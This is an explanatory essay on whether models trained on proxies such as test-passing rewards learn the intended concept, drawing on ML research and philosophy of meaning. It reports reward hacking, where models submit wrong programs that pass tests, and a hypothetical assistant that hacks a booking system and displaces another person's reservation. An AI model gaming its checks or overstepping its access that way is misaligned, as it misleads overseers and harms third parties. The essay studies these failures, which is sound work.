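# Can a Learner Trained Only on Imperfect Proxies Acquire the Target Concept?

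## What it means to acquire a target through a proxy

In machine learning, trainers can seldom train a system directly on what they want it to learn, so they use something they can measure instead, such as users' ratings in place of helpfulness, or test results in place of correct software. The *target* is the concept or goal the trainer wants the learner to acquire. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in used in training. A proxy usually agrees with its target in most cases but not all. The question is whether a learner trained only on the proxy can still acquire the target.

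Code generation is an example in which the proxy and the target are both easy to state. A developer gives a language model a description of a programming task, and the model writes a program. The developer then runs the program against a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. Passing the tests is the proxy for the target, which is a program that does what the description asks on every input the description covers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. According to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), this reward assumes an ideal set of tests, and real sets fall short of that.

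*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The task, from a benchmark of 164 programming exercises called HumanEval, is to return the elements that two lists share, without repeats and in sorted order. ChatGPT's program finds and sorts the shared elements, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order, and back into a list. The program passes all of HumanEval's tests for the task, and for the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 it correctly returns 2, 3. But when both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8, as the project's *EvalPlus Poster* shows. It passes the tests only because of how Python happens to store sets. The standard Python interpreter places the members of a small set of whole numbers roughly by their remainder on division by eight, so numbers below eight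 tend to come out in order, while 8, 1 and 6 (remainders 0, 1 and 6) do not.

ChatGPT's program is a *distinguishing case*, meaning a case that is right by the target and wrong by the proxy, or the reverse. Here the program passes the tests but does not meet the description. Such cases are not rare. HumanEval had 9.6 tests per task on average. When Liu and colleagues raised that to 764, the largest drop in measured success rate among 26 models was 19.3 to 28.9 per cent, depending on how many attempts each model had. Those models are long out of date, but wrong programs still pass tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an automated attacker that found a wrong repair which passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software. Some developers now plan for this. In the training procedure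 described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model examines programs that have passed the tests, and a program that it classes as a successful hack receives no reward.

### How the training works

In *supervised learning* the trainer supplies cases with their answers, such as task descriptions with finished programs, and an algorithm adjusts the learner until it reproduces the answers. In *reinforcement learning* the trainer supplies a score instead, such as a reward for passing tests. The learner produces many outputs, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, in practice a large trained network. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which captures what developers want and is not observed in training, from the proxy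 reward, which is computed in training. They add that a proxy gives the same score to quite different behaviours, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally.

Supervised learning can also use a proxy. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) describes labels that come from a "proxy concept" close to the intended one, such as labels generated with a set of hand-written rules.

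Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes a great deal of code, good and bad. *Fine-tuning* is shorter, later training for a particular purpose, by supervised or reinforcement learning. The reward for passing tests is normally introduced during fine-tuning, so a model that receives "only the proxy" at that stage may already have learned a good deal about correct programs from pretraining.

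After training, the learner is given cases that differ from those it trained on, a change researchers call *distribution shift*. Nodet and colleagues mention a learner that must tell panthers from other savanna animals after training on labels for cats and dogs. The shift can also be very slight, as with ChatGPT's sorting program, for which two lists that shared the numbers 8, 1 and 6 were enough.

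### Three possible results

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model's programs nearly always pass the tests. At least three rules could explain this. The model may have learned to write programs that do what the description asks, which is the target. It may have learned to write programs that pass the tests, which is the proxy. Or it may have learned a third concept that fitted both during training, such as writing programs that resemble those experienced programmers write for similar tasks. If conventional-looking programs were mostly correct and mostly passed, training rewarded all three rules alike.

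A model that follows the target would reject ChatGPT's sorting program or repair its last line. A model that follows the proxy would keep the program as it is, because it scores as high as a correct one. A model that follows the resemblance rule would probably keep it too, but because it reads like ordinary code, regardless of the tests. Two more programs show other ways the three rules can agree or disagree.

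| Program | Target: does what the description asks | Proxy: passes the tests | Third concept: looks like conventional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sorting program | reject | accept | accept |
| A stored list of the tests' answers, with no computation | reject | accept | reject |
| A correct program with an unusual design | accept | accept | reject |

A trainer who tried only the stored list of answers would see the model reject it and might credit the model with the target, when the resemblance rule gives the same verdict. One distinguishing case can rule out the proxy and still leave third concepts standing. To rule those out as well, the trainer has to guess what they might be and find cases that separate them from the target, such as the correct program with an unusual design. (Competent pursuit of a third concept in new situations goes by the name of *goal misgeneralization*,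 and earning a high proxy reward while failing the task is *reward hacking*.)

A wrong program also does not prove that the model lacks the target. People who know what sorting is still write faulty sorting programs, and ChatGPT's superfluous last line looks more like a mistake than a strategy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly argues that passing the tests a model can see while failing the ones it cannot see is not enough to establish reward hacking. It counts a program as a hack only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that would not work elsewhere.

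### Four senses of acquiring a concept

"The model has acquired the concept of a correct program" can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model agrees with the target on the cases it trained on. A high reward does not establish even this, because the reward measures agreement with the proxy. Testing the claim requires a better standard. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used an extended version of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, that raised the number of tests per exercise from about three to about 105. Before any reinforcement learning, 15.30 per cent of a small model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Zhang then trained the model on the original tests and audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests. Only 47.57 per cent were verifiably wrong, with an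 uncertainty range of 36.4 to 60.5. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty extra tests, inputs that the task did not allow and time limits. The extended tests were therefore also a proxy, and the number of real errors depended on human judgement about individual tasks.

A stronger claim is that the model agrees with the target on distinguishing cases, which are cases the proxy gets wrong. To test this, an examiner can run the model's own programs on inputs that no training test covered, or show it finished programs like ChatGPT's and ask whether they are correct. These cases have to come from outside the training signal. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a trainer observes during this kind of training is not enough, in general, even to detect which wrong answers the checker has accepted. Success on distinguishing cases is good evidence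 that the model did not learn the proxy. How strongly it counts against concepts other than the proxy and the target depends on how varied the cases were.

The claim may instead be that the model represents the target internally. A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them from layer to layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. If it predicts well, the hidden states contain that information in readable form. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the hidden states of four language models on right and wrong programs for the same tasks and extracted the direction along which the two groups differed. New programs' positions along that direction identified correct code better than either the probability the model gave to the code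 or the confidence it stated when asked.

It is unclear how robust this signal is. The best accuracies in that work ranged from 41 to 63 per cent at choosing among four programs, where guessing gives 25. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 ways of extracting and testing the signal and found no configuration that was always best. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. On one benchmark, a direction fitted to those pairs separated them accurately but did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. A probe can also pick up incidental features. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts, better than chance, whether the model's first attempt will pass, although the signal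 in that study remained after controlling for length.

Ribeiro's two studies also cannot show whether the model represents the target or the proxy. In both, the researchers sorted programs into right and wrong by running tests, so a signal that separates the two groups could represent either "correct" or "passes the tests". Checking where the signal places a program that passes the tests but is wrong, like ChatGPT's, would help distinguish them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closer to this by measuring a model's judgement of correctness separately from its prediction of what the tests will accept.

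The most demanding claim is that the model uses the target to choose its actions, so that a program's correctness affects whether the model submits it. Finding a representation of the target does not establish this, because later layers may never use what a probe can decode (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers can test whether the model uses a representation by altering it and observing the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state into 16,384 components and removed small groups of them. Removing components to which both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that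 ranked high in sensitivity only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

That is evidence that some of what the probe reads also affects the answer, but it does not show that the model bases its answers on whether statements are true. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and the model's accuracy did not rise. A failed probe is also weak evidence. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places where a probe could read the count but the count no longer affected the prediction. It also found places where a probe could read little but swapping the contents changed the prediction.

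An examiner can also test what guides a model's choices by setting a task in which a wrong program earns the reward, after checking that the model can recognise the program as wrong and can write a correct one. A model guided by the target submits the correct program, even if the wrong one is easier to produce. Some language models submit the rewarded program instead, so knowing the target and acting on it need separate tests. Which of these matters depends on how the model is used. A developer who uses it to review other people's code needs it to judge reliably when the proxy and the target disagree, while one who lets it submit code unsupervised needs it to act on those judgements.

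### Random and systematic error

Proxies also differ in how they go wrong. A *random error* depends on nothing in the case or the response except whether the response is correct. For example, a faulty test machine might pass one wrong program in five at random, so a second run of the same program may give a different result. A *systematic error* is tied to some recognisable property of the case or response, so a learner can predict it. The weak tests make a systematic error when they pass ChatGPT's sorting program, because they pass it every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built both kinds of error into a checker for arithmetic answers. In one version the checker flipped its verdicts with a fixed probability, and in another it accepted any response that contained a particular word.

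The difference between systematic and random errors matters because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, training can teach a policy to set off a systematic error or steer clear of it, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn. The learner needs no insight to do this. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the training method only has to be able to produce the relevant behaviour and favour it. Systematic errors can also penalise correct responses. A checker that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" where its key has "1/2", and a learner can adapt by writing fractions, without getting worse at arithmetic.

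Whether a learner acquires the target, the proxy or a third concept depends on how far the training data narrow down the possible concepts, whether the proxy's errors are random or systematic, and which features the learner tends to pick up when several fit the data. It also depends on what the learner knew before training on the proxy and how strongly that training optimises the proxy. Extra information, such as an outside audit of rewarded answers, can change the result.

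## What the training data cannot decide

If the target and the proxy agree on every training case, the data give a learner no reason to prefer one over the other. For example, a learner might have to accept or reject programs, and be able to read three yes/no features of each: whether the program is correct (A), whether it passes the tests (B) and whether it looks conventional (C). The trainer wants the learner to go by A, but the labels come from B. (Real learners may be unable to read A at all, which makes their task harder.) The three features allow eight kinds of program, but training contains only the four for which A and B agree.

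| A: correct | B: passes the tests | C: looks conventional | Training label | Rule "A and B" | Rule "A if C, otherwise B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject | reject | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject | reject | reject |
| yes | yes | no | accept | accept | accept |
| yes | yes | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| yes | no | no | none | reject | reject |
| yes | no | yes | none | reject | accept |
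| no | yes | no | none | reject | accept |
| no | yes | yes | none | reject | reject |

A complete rule gives a verdict on each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The four training labels eliminate 240 of them, including C on its own, because training contains conventional-looking programs labeled "reject". The remaining 16 agree on the four training kinds and cover every possible pattern of verdicts on the other four. They include A, B and the two rules in the right-hand columns. Training on a million more programs of the same four kinds would not eliminate any of these 16.

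Suppose the trainer adds ChatGPT's sorting program (the last row) and labels it "reject". This eliminates the eight of the 16 rules that accept it, including B. The other eight remain, including A and both right-hand rules. Each further kind of distinguishing case halves the number again, so only A remains once the trainer has labelled all four kinds.

A learner trained on programs labeled by tests could learn to accept correct programs or to accept any program that passes the tests. A wrong program that passes distinguishes these two concepts, but the correct label, "reject", has to come from outside the tests, because the tests would label it "accept" and so rule out correctness. Training data with no distinguishing cases fits both concepts, but once it includes such cases with the tests' labels, it counts against the target. In reinforcement learning, this change can happen without anyone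 noticing, as soon as the model happens to write a wrong program that passes.

The number of cases the trainer needs also depends on which rules the learner considers. If a learner considers only "accept if A", "accept if B" and "accept if C", the original training labels rule out C and the sorting program rules out B, leaving only A. For a learner that considers all 256 rules, the same five kinds of labelled program leave eight rules possible. A learner's tendency to settle on some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well is called its *inductive bias*.

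### Grue and no free lunch

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about everyday concepts in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He picked a future time t and defined an object as *grue* if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald not observed before t. Green and grue correspond to A and B, and those emeralds are the distinguishing cases.

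Whether green or grue has the shorter definition depends on the vocabulary. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion term, *bleen*, for objects that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with these two words would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, otherwise bleen", and would think green was the artificial concept.

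Goodman's argument shows that observations and logic alone do not select green over grue, but it does not show that the two hypotheses are equally credible or that any actual learner is likely to choose grue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe the difficulty as one of specifying what induction is. Even with a guarantee that past patterns will continue, a learner would have no basis for choosing which of the many patterns to continue.

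The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in the 1990s, quantify this. Any of the 16 rules that fit the original training data could be the true one. Whatever verdicts a learner gives on the four unseen kinds of program, one of these rules makes all four verdicts right, four make three right, six make two right, four make one right and one makes none right. The learner therefore averages two right out of four, whether it goes by A, goes by B or tosses a coin. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

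Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion. The average treats every possible truth as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the cases a learner has seen carry no information about unseen ones. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, and they find no good reason in Wolpert's work to suppose that ours is like that. They do accept the weaker claim that any learner that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another learner does well.

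Real problems have structure that random labellings lack. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias towards simple labellings is enough to do well on all problems that have some structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks have biases suited to it. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that learning is hopeless, but they help less with the choice between a target and a proxy. A learner that prefers simple rules would probably discard "A if C, otherwise B", but A and B are equally simple in the example, and in practice the proxy may well be the simpler of the two.

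Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem either. In *cross-validation*, a researcher fits several algorithms to part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist who works this way is also a learning algorithm, so the theorems apply to the scientist too. In the eight-case example, the held-out programs come from the same four kinds as the rest, so A and B both get a perfect score.

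### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Sometimes the training data are a person's behaviour, and the target is what the person wants. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes someone's actions and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a *planner*. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer when the planner is also unknown.

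Suppose a programmer hands in ChatGPT's sorting program, which passes the tests but fails on other inputs. She may want correct programs and have made a mistake, want programs that fail outside the tests and have succeeded, or want nothing in particular and have typed the last line out of habit. Each explanation combines a reward function with a planner, and all three produce the same program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, some planner returns π whatever the reward function is. More observation does not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the complete policy and the environment.

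That planner is contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, three contrived explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.
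- The person always picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits must contain the information in π, because applying its planner to its reward function yields π. Therefore, no such explanation can be much shorter than a description of π. Each of the three contrived explanations consists of π plus a few short instructions, so none is much longer than that minimum.

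The true explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. It reverses the sign of every reward and replaces the planner p with −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel, since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and they add only a few instructions. An observer who prefers simpler explanations therefore cannot reliably tell whether the programmer wants correct programs or incorrect ones.

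These results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short. This is a mild restriction, though the true explanation could have the shortest description of all in a language built for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. They point out that a realistic planner must specify exactly how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

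A simplicity bias can help with ordinary classification because rival rules give different answers on future cases, so new data can rule out the wrong ones. But the rival explanations here always predict the same behaviour. Choosing the wrong one does no harm if a system only has to predict the programmer's next program, but a system that acts on her behalf could do the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that limits how far such a system can hedge. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function consistent with the observations under which its shortfall is at least half of the largest possible.

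### Which reward functions the data can separate

In practice, researchers assume a planner. They usually suppose that people act optimally or are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains ambiguous when that assumption is exactly right and the data are unlimited (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). They group all the reward functions that would generate the same data. No algorithm can use those data to choose within a group, but this does no harm if every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use.

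Demonstrations by a noisily rational person cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward function. One is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the *discount factor*, which multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same for every plan and so doesn't affect the choice between them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the same limit for reward functions that depend only on the situation and the action.

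The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 101 for X and −99 for Y. Both average 1, so a person would behave the same with either.

As long as the environment stays the same, neither change matters, because all the reward functions in the group rank policies in the same order. But suppose the probability of X drops from 50 to 49 per cent. The reward function with equal payoffs still averages 1, while the other now averages −1. If doing nothing earns 0, the action is still the better choice under the first function but not under the second. With larger payoffs, an even smaller shift would cause the same reversal.

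Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this in general. If the new environment's probabilities differ even slightly, or the discount factor changes, reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can then be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. These worst-case results often depend on extreme reward functions like the one in the example. They rule out a guarantee that inferred rewards will work in new environments, but they do not show that such rewards usually fail there.

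Some kinds of data separate more reward functions than others. A person who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but generally not how the rest compare. Many systems learn instead from comparisons, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. In the standard model of a noisy judge, the probability of picking the second is exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two pieces and β measures how consistent the judge is. With β = 1, a judge who picks the second 73 per cent of the time reveals that its total reward is higher by about 1, and a rate of 88 per cent reveals a difference of about 2.

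A judge who never makes mistakes reveals which of two options is better, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity, because the frequency of mistakes can reveal the size of the gap. That size matters when a system must choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The advantage depends on the mistakes following an exact formula that links their frequency to the gap, and on enough repeated comparisons to measure that frequency. Other models of how the judge chooses leave different ambiguities. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work in which a model based on regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, identifies rewards better than one based on the total reward of each piece of behaviour.

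Observing the person in other environments can also help. In the example with X and Y, watching her where X has a probability of 49 per cent would separate the two reward functions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer to new ones, even if they do not completely determine the reward function. More data from the same environment may not help at all, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about repeatedly testing a language model under one kind of evaluation. Extra environments do not necessarily remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a person and her mirror image can behave identically in all of them.

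### When the model of the human is wrong

Everything in the previous section assumes that the model of human behavior is accurate. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a hypothetical example in which it is not. A user asks an assistant for a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees only that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs up. A learner that treats the thumbs up as approval of everything that happened will conclude that she likes having other people's reservations replaced, but she was judging only what she could see.

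Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still ranks policies correctly if it is wrong only about how noisy the person is. It still identifies the best policies under a wider range of errors, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that misjudging the noise level is harmless in a closely related model because a noisier person looks just like one with the same preferences on a smaller scale.

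Errors about the discount factor are more serious. Many methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests that they do not. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within 0.5 of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 already means that the two are nearly unrelated. The reason is that the terms added by potential shaping cancel only at the discount factor they were designed for. At any other factor, they leave a remainder proportional to the error and to Φ, which can be arbitrarily large.

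They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. This is less worrying in practice because, as they point out, the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a more hopeful result. If some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as that function does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative results, which come from cases the condition excludes, where the reward function that explains the behaviour is far from the true one. It is hard to tell from the learned reward whether a given person meets the condition. According to *Inverse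 Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), even a wrong model of behaviour implies a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

A model can also be right in most situations and wrong in a few. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two worlds whose true rewards differ only in the situations where the feedback is faulty. When the learner can ask only a limited number of questions, how hard it is to tell the worlds apart and act well depends on how common those situations are, how biased the feedback is there and how much reward is at stake.

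### Choosing the assumptions

Learning a target is still possible, because every successful learner relies on assumptions that go beyond its data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms should be understood as taking two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen. The result is justified relative to that choice. The learner that considers only single-feature rules is justified in settling on A after seeing the sorting program if and only if the right rule depends on one feature.

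Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion about goals. People often agree when they judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could derive them from observed behaviour alone. In practice, this raises the question of which assumptions hold for a particular proxy and whether anyone can check them.

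Some recent work tries to make fewer assumptions or to find where the data are insufficient. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for a person who is still learning what to do, whereas earlier methods treat the person's policy as fixed. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot identifies which features its teacher's examples left unsettled and asks the teacher to compare behaviours relevant to them. This is a search for distinguishing cases, and it can work only for features the robot already represents.

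Other assumptions cannot be checked in this way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a system that learns from comparisons made by several experts of unknown reliability and estimates how far to trust each one. The comparisons determine the reward function only up to a shift and a change of scale, and the scale factor can be negative. A reward function that reverses every preference therefore fits just as well if the system also reverses which experts it trusts. The method avoids this by trusting all the experts equally at the start, so that a reliable majority moves the reward function toward the correct preferences. If most of the experts were consistently wrong, the method would tend to learn the reversed preferences, and the comparisons alone could not reveal the mistake.

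## Philosophical accounts of which concept a learner has

A learner whose training fits both the target and the proxy will still respond in some way to the next program it sees, and it is natural to say that it has learned one concept or the other. Philosophers have asked what would make such a statement true, which is a different question from what an observer can infer from the data. There could be a fact about which concept the learner has that its behaviour does not reveal, or there could be no such fact.

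Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold Fowler, 1914) contains an early version of the problem. Socrates observes that equal sticks and stones can seem equal in one respect and unequal in another, whereas equality itself never seems unequal. He concludes that equality is different from the equal things people see, even though seeing them brings it to mind. People also notice that the sticks fall short of exact equality, and Socrates argues that anyone who judges that one thing falls short of another must already know the other. He takes this as evidence that learning is recollection and that the soul existed before birth.

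Plato's argument applies only to a learner that judges its examples to be imperfect. A model could accept some programs and reject others without treating any passing program as a poor example of a correct one. The learner also may not need to have the standard first. A carpenter who has seen only roughly equal sticks can rank pairs by how closely they match, and from there form the idea of a perfect match. But Plato is right that a model needs a standard other than the tests if it is to treat ChatGPT's sorting program as defective even though it passes them. Plato thought we acquired such standards in a previous life, but a language model may have acquired one in pretraining.

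### Kripke's sceptic

Plato assumes that there is a fact about which concept a person has grasped. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument, drawn from Wittgenstein, that there is no such fact. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past sums fit both addition and *quaddition*, which Kripke defines as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When she is asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic replies that she has always meant quaddition by "plus", so her answer should be 5.

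This resembles Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, but Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the woman meant, not only that anyone could know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then challenges her to name the fact that made her mean addition. If she cites a rule she learned, such as counting out both groups and then counting the total, the sceptic can reinterpret the word "count", which she has also used only finitely often. If she says that addition is simpler, Kripke replies that simplicity can favour one hypothesis over another only if there is already some fact for the hypotheses to be about.

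A more promising candidate is her disposition to give the sum, including for numbers she has never met. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for her to add, so the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. He also objects that a disposition is a fact about what she will answer, while the meaning of "plus" determines which answer is correct. People who are disposed to make mistakes when they add can still mean addition by "plus".

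The same objections apply to the program-writing model. Researchers can test it on any number of new tasks, but *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its dispositions are also finite. Mistakes are the more practical difficulty, because a model that submits ChatGPT's sorting program may have made a mistake or done what it aimed to do.

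In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for a fact inside the speaker. People count as meaning addition if their answers hold up under correction by a community. *Rethinking Evaluation* notes that a community keeps correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is judged against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. HumanEval's original tests were such a record, and Liu and colleagues' additional tests corrected it. Kripke's account explains why the sorting program is wrong, but a developer cannot learn from it what the model has learned.

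### The frog and the disjunction problem

Other philosophers look for the missing fact in what causes the learner's internal states. On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever causes it, so a brain state caused by dogs means *dog*. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state. The theory then implies that the state means *dog or fox*, and that someone who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty, the *disjunction problem*, its best-known form in 1984. A solution has to separate the causes that fix a state's meaning from those that merely trigger it, without relying on what anyone means or intends, since meaning is the thing to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that no proposed solution has won general agreement.

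The standard example is a frog that feeds by darting out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Some state in its visual system triggers the tongue. Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that all the flies around the frog are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else is. The state could then mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. The choice matters when someone tosses a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps. The frog has made an error if the state means *fly* or *food*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*.

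Suppose the program-writing model has a similar state. It becomes active when the model chooses a program, and it causes the model to submit that program. (A real network may have no single state that does this.) In training, nearly all the programs that activated this "submit" state were correct, passed the tests and looked conventional. ChatGPT's sorting program activates it too. The model has made an error if the state means *correct*, but not if it means *passes the tests*.

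### Learning periods and dependence

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that which concept a learner has depends on what causes the learner's internal state during teaching. A teacher makes sure that dogs, and not foxes or stuffed toys, trigger a state in the child, until that state acquires the function of indicating dogs. If a fox triggers it later, the child is mistaken. The frog's detector is presumably innate rather than taught, so this account does not settle what it represents.

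Fodor objected that a fox shown to the child just before the lessons ended would have set off the state too, so the lessons fit *dog or fox* as well as *dog*. A causal theory can't reply that the teacher meant *dog*, because that would explain the child's meaning by the teacher's. The program-writing model is in a worse position than the child, because a teacher who heard the child call a fox a dog would correct the child, but the tests would have rewarded the model if it had written ChatGPT's sorting program during training.

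Dretske returned to the problem in 1986 with the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in the sea leads them down to the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet can pull them upwards to their death. Whether their own magnets have then misled them depends on whether the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud or magnetic north, and Dretske could find nothing to settle this. He suggested that a creature's state has a definite meaning only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be what the state means. A frog with a single innate detector would fail this condition. Dretske later seems to have dropped the condition as a general requirement, and philosophers dispute whether it works.

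The condition suggests looking at how a model judges programs. One model might rely only on features that correlated with passing the tests. Another might trace a program's steps, compare its output with that of a slower program known to be correct, and learn further methods when these fail. The second model's submit state would be harder to explain as a response to the tests alone.

Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, ignores the learner's history. A state means *dog* if three conditions hold:

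- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at a single time, and is not merely a matter of how the state arose.

Foxes set off the state because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would too, but dogs could still set it off if foxes didn't. For the frog, this reasoning favours the concept *small dark moving thing*. If small dark moving things no longer triggered the tongue, flies wouldn't either, but pellets would still trigger it if all flies turned white.

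On this theory, the model's submit state means *correct* if wrong programs activate it only because correct ones do. This is the case if the model submits the sorting program because it takes the program to be correct. If correct programs activate the state only because they pass the tests, the dependence is reversed and the state means *passes the tests*.

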